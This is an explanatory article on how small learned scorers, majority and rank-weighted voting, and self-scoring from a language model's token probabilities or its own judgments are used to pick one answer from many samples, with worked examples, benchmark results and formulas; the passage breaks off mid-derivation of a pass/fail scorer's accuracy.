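# Small learned scorers and self-scoring for choosing among a language model's samples

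## Choosing one answer from many samples

A large language model can give different answers to the same question. Developers use this to raise accuracy without retraining the model, by sampling many solutions and picking one. The gain depends on how well they pick. One approach is to train a second model, usually a small one, to give each solution a score meant to reflect its correctness. Another uses the sampled model itself, taking either the probabilities it assigned to the words in each solution or the grade it gives when prompted to evaluate that solution. A plain vote among the final answers needs no scores, so a scoring method is worth using only if it picks correct answers more often than the vote does.

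The *generator* is the model that produces the answers, and a *candidate* is one sampled solution, including both its reasoning and its final answer. A *learned scorer* is a separate model trained to score candidates, which papers also call a verifier, reranker or reward model. *Self-scoring* means ranking candidates by the generator's own token probabilities or its own judgment, with no added training. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) studies self-scoring by judgment, in which the generator rates each of its own candidates under a fixed prompt and the highest-rated one is chosen.

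### From producing an answer to recognising one

A generator writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a raw number z for every token in its vocabulary, then gives each token a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one, and in the limit the generator writes the same text every time. At a positive temperature, it draws the next token at random using these probabilities, so it chooses likely tokens often but not always.

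If each draw has a 2% chance of picking a token other than the most likely one, fewer than 2% of 200-token solutions will match the zero-temperature text to the end. Most departures change only the wording, but some change a step of the arithmetic, and the generator then builds the rest of the solution on the changed step. In 2021 OpenAI described this sensitivity to single mistakes as a significant challenge for the models of the time, which could rarely recover once a solution had gone wrong.

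The same randomness also lets a generator that usually fails at a problem sometimes solve it. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, a hundred independent attempts include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. But about 95 of the hundred are wrong, and the correct ones aren't labeled.

*Coverage*, or pass@N, is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate among N. It caps the accuracy of any method that picks one candidate. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how far selection can fall below that cap, using 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 competition problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The methods tested included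 majority voting and an off-the-shelf reward model. The reward model was not trained on these candidates, so the result is better evidence of the room for improvement than of what learned scorers can do.

Coverage counts only final answers, and *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) warns that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to grade-school problems that had correct final answers. They judged the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them, including most of those for problems the generator rarely solved, so high coverage usually means there is a soundly reasoned solution for a scorer to find.

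The difficulty of choosing an answer disappears in fields where a proof checker or a suite of unit tests can examine every candidate. Higher coverage then leads almost directly to higher accuracy, but word problems have no such checker.

### Three selection rules

*Best-of-N* samples N candidates and returns the one with the highest score from either a learned scorer or self-scoring. It can return a correct answer that appears only once, but a single inflated score can also make it return a wrong one.

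*Majority voting*, or self-consistency, ignores scores and returns the most common final answer among the candidates. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on their answer more than incorrect ones do. With 40 samples from PaLM-540B, a large Google model, it raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Despite its name, the method doesn't require a majority, only more votes than any other answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 samples per problem from a one-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the vote was correct on 45% of problems, although only 20% of problems had more than half their samples correct.

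*Weighted voting* adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest sum. Even a rough score helps when votes are few. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) drew two samples per problem, so a plain vote could not settle a disagreement. The plain vote got 70.0%, while a vote weighted by a lightweight learned scorer got 72.7%.

A small invented case shows how the three rules can part. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells three quarters of the rolls, and then bakes 10 more. How many rolls are there now? The baker starts with 72, sells 54, keeps 18 and ends with 28. Eight candidates give three different answers:

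| Final answer | Reasoning | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | forgets the last 10 rolls | 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 4 | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| 28 | correct | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.10 |
| 64 | adds 10 to the rolls sold | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Majority voting returns 18, best-of-N returns 64 and weighted voting returns 28, which is the correct answer. Weighted voting succeeds here only because of the numbers in this example. If the single high-scoring candidate, 64, had been correct, only best-of-N would have found it.

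Weighted voting also depends on the size of the scores, while best-of-N depends only on their ranking. Adding 2 to every score in the table keeps the ranking of candidates the same but changes the sums to 9.10 for 18, 8.10 for 28 and 2.95 for 64, so the weighted vote switches to the wrong answer. Large, nearly equal scores make a weighted vote behave much like a plain one. Wang and colleagues found this when they weighted votes by the generator's own length-adjusted probabilities, which were so close together that the weighted vote scored 74.1%, against 74.4% for the plain vote.

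Weighted voting has a better record with learned scorers, though not a uniform one. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) compared the three rules on grade-school problems with three generators, and weighted voting did best with each. With the strongest generator, best-of-N reached 65.9% and the plain vote 80.0%, while weighting the vote by the same scores that best-of-N used raised it to 82.3%. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found the same order on a 2025 mathematics contest with 32 candidates: 60.8% for best-of-N, 66.6% for the plain vote and 68.8% for the weighted vote. But *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tried weighted voting with its own scorer and found no gain over best-of-N.

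### The test problems

Five sets of problems recur in this research.

- **GSM8K** holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- **MATH-500** is a set of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics.
- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A year's two papers hold only 30 problems, so a single problem moves a score by more than three points.
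- **OlympiadBench** collects olympiad-level problems in mathematics and science.
- **Countdown** asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target, for instance 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 9.

GSM8K no longer separates leading models. Bay and Yearick found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, answered 93% of a GSM8K sample correctly on a single attempt. The benchmark is still useful for testing selection methods on small generators, which make enough mistakes to leave room for improvement. AIME is harder, but how much harder depends on how the generator works. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) sampled three generators of four to seven billion parameters, and the pools of samples contained a correct solution for about 94 to 95% of GSM8K problems but only 14 to 22% of AIME problems. In *Compare to Correct* (2026), by contrast, Qwen3-4B wrote out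 a long deliberation before each answer, and best-of-N with self-scoring reached 82% on the 2024 AIME.

Countdown is artificial, but it is useful for research because researchers can generate as many problems as they like. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) also points out that checking an answer is much simpler than finding one. In real use, a few lines of code would check the answers, so a high score on Countdown is better evidence of what a scorer can learn than of any practical need for it.

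### Measuring a selection method

The simplest measure is accuracy over all problems. The *selection gap* is coverage minus the accuracy of the chosen answers. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) used a small learned scorer to choose among eight candidates per problem from Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, coverage was 96.0% and accuracy 88.3%, a gap of 7.7 points; on MATH-500, the gap was 30.3 points. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) divides the selector's gain over a single sample by the gain a perfect selector would make. In Bay and Yearick's MATH-500 data, single samples were right about 27% of the time, the vote was right 45% of the time, and coverage was 88%, so the vote recovered roughly 30% of the possible gain.

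The *scorer advantage* is accuracy with the learned scorer minus accuracy with self-scoring on the same candidates. It can mislead unless majority-vote accuracy is reported too. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained a scorer for a generator with 0.6 billion parameters and compared selection methods on 32 candidates per problem. On GSM8K, the learned scorer reached 76.5% and self-scoring by token probability reached 63.1%, an advantage of 13.4 points. Majority voting reached 75.4%, and Korman attributes the 1.1-point difference between it and the learned scorer to noise.

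Those percentages cover only *mixed* problems, whose candidates include both correct and incorrect ones. All selection methods get the same result on every other problem, so leaving those problems out makes the differences between methods look larger. The difference over all problems equals the difference on mixed problems times the fraction of problems that are mixed. In Korman's Countdown test, 3,483 of the 5,000 problems were mixed, so a 21.2-point advantage for the scorer on those problems is 14.8 points over the full set. On GSM8K, 472 of the 1,319 test problems were mixed, so a 13.4-point difference becomes 4.8 points.

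Accuracy on mixed problems isolates the skill of choosing, while accuracy over all problems shows what a user would gain. The mixed set changes with the generator and with N, so figures from different set-ups cannot be compared directly. Each needs its own random-choice baseline, which is already 63.8% on Korman's mixed GSM8K problems. In an extreme case, *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) reports that all five answers agreed in 88% of its pools for graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A perfect selector could have added only three points to the accuracy of the first sample.

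*Within-problem AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking directly. It is the chance that a correct candidate outscores an incorrect one for the same problem, averaged over problems that have both; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It can reveal a weak scorer even when accuracy is high. One of Li and Zhu's scorers, which used only the text of each solution, reached 82.2% accuracy on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.519, so most of that accuracy came from the generator.

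However, a high AUROC does not guarantee that best-of-N will return a correct answer. In the baker's problem, each of the three correct candidates outscores four of the five incorrect ones, so the correct candidate scores higher in 12 of 15 comparisons and the AUROC is 0.8. Best-of-N still returns a wrong answer, because it selects the highest-scoring candidate, which is the remaining incorrect one.

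Researchers also want to know how accuracy changes with the number of candidates, and sampling afresh for every number is expensive. The older practice was to draw k candidates at random from a large pool, take the top-scoring one, and average over several repeats, which leaves noise in the result. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the draws with an exact count over all subsets of size k. Sort the N candidates in the pool from highest score to lowest, number them from 0, and let αᵢ be 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 if not. Then

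$$\text{Best-of-}k=\sum_{i=0}^{N-k}\alpha_i\,\frac{\binom{N-1-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

For candidate i to rank first in a subset, the subset must contain it and take its other k − 1 members from the N − i − 1 candidates ranked below it. The binomial coefficient in the numerator counts those subsets, and the one in the denominator counts all subsets of size k. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with N = 10 and k = 4 in which the candidates numbered 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7 are correct. The first four of these contribute 84, 35, 20 and 4 subsets. Candidate 7 contributes none, since only two candidates rank below it and the subset needs three. The estimate is 143/210, or about 0.68. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over problems.

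For the baker's eight candidates, the formula gives 0.375 for k = 1, 0.554 for k = 3, 0.486 for k = 4 and zero for k = 8. Larger subsets are more likely to include the wrong candidate that scored 0.95, which is chosen whenever it is present.

The formula assumes that no two candidates have the same score. It removes the noise from drawing subsets at random, but not the noise from which N candidates were sampled. At k = N there is only one subset, so researchers sample more candidates than the k they report. Hosseini and colleagues drew 128 per problem to estimate best-of-64. A vote depends on every candidate in the subset, not just the top one, so voting results still tend to rely on randomly drawn subsets. Montgomery and colleagues average the results of 1,000 draws per problem.

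## How learned scorers and self-scores are computed

Best-of-N and weighted voting need a score for each sample but don't specify how to compute it. A learned scorer is trained on labeled solutions to produce the score, while a self-score comes from a formula or from prompting the generator again.

### The recipe of 2021

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, also set the pattern for training scorers. It used models from the GPT-3 family, mainly with 6 and 175 billion parameters, and the generator and scorer were the same size by default. The procedure had four steps.

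1. Fine-tune GPT-3 on the 7,500 training problems and their human-written solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data. The result is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all, and label each one correct if its final answer matches the reference answer.
3. Train a second model, the scorer, for one epoch to predict these labels.
4. Answer each test problem by best-of-N with 100 candidates.

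The generator's training stopped early to keep its solutions varied. With more epochs, its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. The generator had become overconfident, and its samples covered fewer different solutions.

A program can label solutions by checking their final answers. This takes almost no effort, but the program occasionally marks a solution correct even though its reasoning is flawed.

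The scorer was a language model with two extra parameters. The researchers reserved one vocabulary token for scoring, and the extra parameters rescaled and shifted the model's raw output for that token to give a prediction. They trained the scorer to reduce the squared difference between this prediction and the label and, in equal measure, to predict the next token in the human-written solutions. Training on both tasks worked better than training on the labels alone. Starting the scorer from the generator's weights worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3.

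By default, the scorer predicted after every token whether the finished solution would be labeled correct. Scorers trained this way learned more slowly at first but became more accurate than scorers that made a single prediction at the end, which soon showed signs of overfitting. The researchers suggested that predicting after every token pushes a scorer to judge the reasoning and not merely memorize final answers. But single-prediction scorers reached a similar level once training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to limit overfitting, so much of the benefit may have come from reduced overfitting.

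Scoring every token also shows where a scorer's estimate changes. In one of the paper's hand-picked examples, the score falls after the solution wrongly states that someone spent $64 on purchases that add up to $88. In another, a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning gets a low score, although the labeling rule would have marked it correct.

With the full training set, a 6B generator and a 6B scorer slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175B model, a gain the paper equates to a 30-fold increase in model size. But the larger model gave only one answer per problem, while the smaller pair produced and scored a hundred. If computation per token is proportional to model size, the smaller pair used about seven times as much computation per problem. The paper also did not test a vote over the larger model's samples, a method Wang and colleagues introduced the following year. With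 small training sets, choosing the highest-scored of 100 samples was no better than taking a single answer from the fine-tuned generator.

All the models had a calculator, whose result replaced the generator's own output whenever the generator marked a calculation in the right format. This removed many arithmetic errors that a scorer would otherwise have had to detect.

The researchers then varied the sizes of the generator and the scorer separately. A large generator with a small scorer did significantly better than a small generator with a large scorer, and scorers remained effective even when much smaller than the generator. From this they inferred that a scorer may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking solutions thoroughly. The first result is weak evidence for that, since a larger generator produces more correct candidates, which helps any selection method.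 The second is better evidence, because a fine-tuned 6B model solved only about a fifth of the test problems in one attempt, so a scorer of that size was unlikely to be working out most of the answers itself.

### Training a scorer on pairs

Most current scorers are smaller, and many learn from comparisons between candidates. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. It gives each contestant i a strength exp(rᵢ), and the probability that i beats j is i's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. This equals σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents this as the standard way to train a reward model on human preferences, where each comparison records which of two replies a person preferred. In mathematics, human comparisons aren't needed because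 a correct solution beats an incorrect one by definition.

Montgomery and colleagues built their scorer from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an open reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced its output layer, which computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, with a two-layer network that computes a single number for the whole candidate. They took 32,000 training problems, ranging from Chinese school exams to olympiads, and collected one solution to each problem from each of ten models. Grading software compared the final answers with the reference answers. They dropped problems on which all ten solutions were right or all ten were wrong, since these gave no contrast between solutions, and 11,420 groups of solutions remained. They trained the scorer for one epoch on four graphics processors.

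Let C be the set of correct solutions, I the set of incorrect ones and r the scores. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|C|\,|I|}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{j\in I}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}(r^2)$$

The double sum covers every pairing of a correct solution with an incorrect one. A pair adds little to the sum when the correct solution scores much higher, and a lot when the incorrect one scores higher. The last term, with λ = 0.01, mildly penalizes scores far from zero.

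Suppose a correct candidate scores 1.2 and an incorrect one scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.690, and the ranking term is −log 0.690 = 0.371. The penalty adds 0.005 × (1.2² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.004, for a total of 0.375. If the two scores are swapped, the ranking term rises to 1.171.

The main alternative is cross-entropy, which is computed separately for each candidate. It converts the score r into a probability σ(r) that the candidate is correct. The loss is −log σ(r) for a correct candidate and −log(1 − σ(r)) for an incorrect one. The table compares the two losses, averaging cross-entropy over the two candidates and omitting the penalty.

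| Score of correct candidate | Score of incorrect candidate | Ranking loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.371 | 0.588 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.171 | 0.988 |
| 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.371 | 2.703 |

In the last row, both scores have gone up by 5. The ranking loss stays the same because it constrains only differences between scores (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, 2025). Cross-entropy rises steeply because the scorer now predicts a 99.5% chance that the incorrect candidate is correct.

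Such a shift can change the result of a weighted vote, as it did in the baker's problem. The penalty term in Montgomery and colleagues' loss keeps scores from drifting far but makes some of them negative. A negative weight would make an extra vote count against an answer, so these raw scores need converting, for instance with σ, before being used as weights.

A scorer can lower its cross-entropy without learning to choose among candidates. For example, a generator might solve one problem nine times in ten and another only once in ten. A scorer that gives 0.9 to every candidate for the easy problem and 0.1 to every candidate for the hard one has a cross-entropy of 0.33, less than half the 0.69 it would have if it gave 0.5 to everything, but it can't tell correct candidates from incorrect ones on either problem. A ranking loss over pairs from the same problem is 0.69 for both scorers, so a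 scorer can't lower it just by learning which problems are hard.

In principle this favors the ranking loss, but the evidence is mixed. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites a comparison of several losses in which Bradley-Terry produced the best scorer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that models trained as ordinary classifiers generally beat Bradley-Terry ones. However, it tested small networks and decision trees instead of full language models, and it studied human preferences, so the result may not carry over to mathematics. *AceMath* (2024) used the Bradley-Terry loss on six solutions per problem and reports that processing all the comparisons in a group together takes less computation than processing pairs one at a time.

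A scorer's accuracy also depends on which text it is given. Reasoning models write a long deliberation and then a short, clean solution. Montgomery and colleagues removed the deliberation, which contains most of the reasoning, and scored only the solution. A second scorer they trained on the full text was less accurate on 691 held-out sets of candidates under every selection rule they tried. Other learned scorers use the generator's internal activations instead of text.

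Because the scorer is trained on solutions from ten models, it is not fitted to a single generator's output, unlike the 2021 scorers. But the ten models differ greatly in strength, so the scorer could lower its loss by recognizing the style of the stronger ones, which would not help it choose among candidates from the same generator.

### Scores from the generator's probabilities

The cheapest self-scores use numbers that the generator has already computed. Write y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of a candidate and pᵢ(v) for the probability that the generator gave to token v at position i. The total log-probability is

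$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(y_i)$$

which is the logarithm of the chance of sampling exactly this text, and the mean log-probability is L/n. Some papers report perplexity, exp(−L/n), instead. Choosing the lowest perplexity is the same as choosing the highest mean.

The total and the mean can disagree even on very short candidates. In the baker's problem, suppose one candidate stops after "72 − 54 = 18" and another stops after "72 − 54 = 18, 18 + 10 = 28". Each number, each symbol and the stop counts as one token. The generator gave the five tokens they share at the start probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. It then gave the stop a probability of 0.6 and the comma 0.4. Each of the six tokens after the comma had a probability of 0.97.

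| Final answer | Tokens | Total log-probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (wrong) | 6 | −1.16 | −0.19 |
| 28 (correct) | 12 | −1.74 | −0.15 |

The total log-probability ranks 18 first, while the mean ranks 28 first. No log-probability is above zero, so the total never rises as a solution gets longer, which favors solutions that leave out a step. The mean rises whenever the added tokens are more predictable than the average so far. That helps the correct candidate here, but a predictable sentence of padding would also have raised the mean.

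Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, averaged log-probabilities instead of adding them up, because harder questions often need longer answers, and longer answers tend to have lower totals. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found the opposite bias in the mean, which tended to be higher for longer responses among 64 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The mean also favored responses that never reached an answer. Many of these repeated themselves, and repeated text is very predictable.

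On multiple-choice questions, where the answers are short, the total can work better than the mean. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, used both to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of difficult science questions, the total had an AUROC of 0.753 and the mean had 0.555. This test compared answers to different questions, so it does not show how well either score would choose among candidates for the same problem.

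Both scores use only the probability of the token that the generator actually sampled. Two further scores take in the whole distribution at each position. Negative entropy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{V}p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

where V is the size of the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability at every position, and it falls as the probability spreads out. Self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues proposed, measures how far each distribution is from uniform, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

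$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p_i(v)\bigr)$$

It is zero for a uniform distribution and has no upper limit.

Negative entropy and self-certainty have similar formulas but weight tokens very differently. Negative entropy multiplies each token's log probability by its probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly count. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends mostly on very unlikely tokens, which make up nearly all of the vocabulary.

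| Probabilities at one position | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | −0.71 | 2.42 |

In the second row, the generator splits most of its probability almost evenly between two tokens, so negative entropy is lower. Self-certainty is higher because the other two tokens have probabilities closer to zero. A high self-certainty can therefore mean that the generator nearly ruled out most continuations, even if it didn't strongly favor a single one.

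A vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and some providers reveal only the most likely few at each position. A common substitute averages −log p over only the top k tokens. *DeepConf*, a 2025 method for weighting and filtering samples by confidence, uses this version. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains why a higher average indicates more confidence, even though −log p is larger for less likely tokens. As the top token takes more of the probability, the other top-k tokens get less, and their negative logarithms grow.

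Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested top-20 versions of these scores on the same responses from five models, using AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. Average within-problem AUROC was 0.615 for self-certainty, but only 0.532 for negative entropy and 0.528 for the log-probability of the top token, which is barely better than guessing. The gap between formulas was widest for Qwen3-8B, at 0.672 for self-certainty against 0.499 for negative entropy. Negative entropy was slightly ahead on the smaller Gemma 4 model, and no formula exceeded 0.53 on GPT-OSS-20B. A self-score that works for one model may therefore be useless for another.

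The scores did better at telling easy questions from hard ones. When a model solved two questions at different rates, the one it solved more often had the higher average self-certainty 73% of the time. This affects how to read published results, because many papers compute a single AUROC over all responses to all questions. Zhou and colleagues did so for a closely related score, the gap in log-probability between the first and the twentieth token. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, but on pairs of responses to the same question the score was right only 58.3% of the time. About 99% of the pairs in the pool joined responses to different questions, so the pooled figure measures almost nothing about how well the score chooses among responses to the same question.

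Part of the problem is that certainty depends on the kind of text. In all five models, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation scored higher on average than ordinary words, as did the later pieces of words that are split into several tokens. A candidate that writes its steps as equations can therefore score higher than one that explains the same steps in prose. Leaving out the later pieces of words did not reliably improve the rankings.

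The position of the tokens mattered more. The scores hardly separated correct responses from incorrect ones early in a response and were useful mainly near the end. Scoring only the final answer's tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.633, slightly higher than scoring the whole response.

### Voting by rank

Self-certainty alone is less accurate than majority voting. With 64 samples per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH test set, Kang and colleagues got 56.7% by choosing the most certain candidate and 63.4% by majority voting. Weighting the votes by raw self-certainty brings back the problem of scale. Averaging each answer's scores is even worse, at 32.9%, because an answer that appears only once can be chosen because of one high score.

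Their solution was to discard the scores and keep the ranking. Number the N candidates from r = 1 for the highest score to r = N for the lowest, and give each one

$$v(r)=(N-r+1)^p$$

votes for its final answer. The exponent p sets how much the ranking counts. At p = 0 every candidate has one vote, which is majority voting. As p grows, the top candidate outweighs all the others together, which is best-of-N. Kang and colleagues call the rule Borda voting, after a traditional method of counting ranked ballots.

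The rule works with any score, including a learned one. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the baker's eight candidates gave the answer 64 once, then 28 three times, then 18 four times. At p = 1, the top candidate gets 8 votes and each one after it gets one fewer, down to 1 for the last.

| p | Votes for 18 | Votes for 28 | Votes for 64 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 5.14 | 5.13 | 1.87 | 18 |
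| 1 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 28 |
| 5 | 1,300 | 27,708 | 32,768 | 64 |

Adding 2 to every score, which flipped the ordinary weighted vote, changes nothing here. But the choice of p decides the result.

On MATH, the best p rose from about 0.5 with 8 samples to 1.2 with 64. Kang and colleagues suggest 0.3 for up to 16 samples and 1.2 for 32 or more, but warn that the best value may depend on the model and the problems. With 64 samples, the rank-weighted vote reached 64.1% at p = 1.2, 0.7 points above the plain vote, but fell to 60.0% at p = 2, well below the plain vote. They compared these values on the test problems, so someone who has to choose p in advance will probably get slightly lower accuracy than the best figure.

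Zhou and colleagues used p = 1 and ranked candidates by certainty over the last 500 tokens. With 256 samples per question, accuracy averaged 79.7%, compared with 78.7% for the plain vote, and four of the five models improved. A wrong answer can win even when the ranking is perfect. For example, if four of five candidates share a wrong answer and the correct one ranks first, the wrong answer wins at p = 1 by ten votes to five.

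### Prompting the generator to judge

Token probabilities measure how predictable a text was, not whether it is right. The alternative is to prompt the generator to judge its own solution.

Kadavath and colleagues did this with a two-way choice. Their prompt contained the question and a proposed answer, and then asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the option "True" as its next token, so the model does not have to write anything. Phalod computes it from the raw numbers for the two words:

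$$P(\text{True})=\sigma(\ell_{\text{True}}-\ell_{\text{False}})$$

where each ℓ combines the different spellings of the word in the vocabulary, such as those with a capital letter or a leading space.

The largest model Kadavath and colleagues tested, with 52 billion parameters, was much more likely to be correct on answers to which it gave a P(True) above 50% than on its answers overall. Without examples in the prompt, most P(True) values were close to 50%, even when they separated right answers from wrong ones. Values this close together can still be used for best-of-N, but they add little to a weighted vote. Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt spread the values out and brought them closer to the actual success rates.

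Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie near the boundary between what it accepts and what it rejects, or that it is overconfident about them. Judgment improved when the prompt also listed five of the model's sampled answers for comparison, with a large gain for short factual answers and smaller gains for GSM8K solutions and code. Because the list shows which answers recur, it gives the model some of the information that a vote uses.

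How well P(True) works depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. Phalod found that P(True) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's AUROC on the science questions to 0.886, from 0.753 with total log-probability. A DeepSeek model of similar size got 0.463 with P(True), slightly worse than guessing. On questions built around popular misconceptions, TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, got 0.363, so it tended to give higher values to its wrong answers. Rewording the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's AUROC from 0.620 to 0.548 on the same questions. These results all come from multiple-choice questions, and P(True) may perform differently on long solutions.

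In written self-verification, the generator writes out a check of the candidate before giving a verdict. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses this form, with a verdict of correct or incorrect, and cites earlier work that found it more stable than a multiple-choice format. Writing out the check lets the model redo a calculation, which a single-token reply does not. But a two-way verdict is a crude score, since at least four of any eight candidates must get the same one. Running several checks on each candidate and averaging the verdicts breaks some of these ties. Asking for a grade on a longer scale also breaks some, but models tend to reuse a few grades, which limits the benefit.

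Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, get a finer score from the same written check. They use a scale of 20 grades and, instead of taking the grade that the model writes, compute the average grade weighted by the model's probabilities:

$$R=\sum_{g=1}^{G}p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

where p(v_g) is the probability of the token for grade g and φ(v_g) is the grade's numerical value. Suppose that a model gives one candidate a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most likely grade is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 6.8.

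Kwok and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out through the command line. Conventional grading gave both attempts the same grade in 27% of comparisons. Using the probabilities of 20 grades instead of one raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 repeated checks raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded attempts from a range of agents, so this was not self-scoring, but a generator can grade its own candidates with the same formula.

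### What each score needs

The scores differ most in how much labeled data and extra computation they need. A model can read a text in a single pass but needs a new pass for every token it writes, so writing out a check can take as much computation as generating the solution being checked. The figures below assume that the system saved the generator's probabilities during sampling; otherwise, the generator has to read each candidate once more.

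| Score | Input | Labels needed | Extra passes per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer | problem and candidate | many solutions labeled correct or incorrect | one, by the scorer |
| Total or mean log-probability | probabilities of the sampled tokens | none | none |
| Negative entropy | all probabilities at each position | none | none |
| Self-certainty | all probabilities at each position, or the top k | none; a few labeled problems to set p for rank voting | none |
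| P(True) | problem and candidate, sometimes with other samples | none, or a few examples in the prompt | one, by the generator |
| Written self-verification | problem and candidate | none | one for each token of the check, times the number of checks |

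## What theory predicts as the number of samples grows

As the number of samples N grows, the pool becomes more likely to contain a correct candidate, but the selection rule can become less likely to pick a correct candidate when there is one. Whether a larger pool helps depends on both probabilities.

Suppose that each sample solves a given problem with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one correct candidate is then

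$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each sample independently has probability p = 0.2 of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 0.59 for 4 samples and 0.97 for 16. With p = 0.02, that chance is only 0.28 for 16 samples and 0.73 for 64, but it still tends to 1 as the number of samples grows.

The formula applies to a single problem. Using a benchmark's average success rate in it overstates coverage, because problems differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27%. If all problems were equally hard, ten samples would give 96% coverage. Using each problem's own success rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

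### A scorer that only passes or fails candidates

The simplest learned scorer either passes or fails each candidate. It passes a correct candidate with probability t, its true-positive rate, and an incorrect one with probability f, its false-positive rate. All passing candidates tie for the highest score, so best-of-N picks one of them at random. If none passes, it picks at random from all the candidates.

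A sample is correct and passes with probability pt. It is incorrect and passes with probability (1 − p)f. Write s for the sum of the two, the chance that a sample passes at all. At least one of N samples passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. Each passing candidate is correct with probability pt/s, no matter how many others pass, so a random choice among them is correct with the same probability. When nothing passes, the random pick is a rejected candidate, which is correct with probability p(1 − t)/(1 − s). Accuracy is therefore

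$$A_N=\frac{pt}{s}\bigl[1-(1-s)^N\bigr]+p(1-t)(1-s)^{N-1}$$

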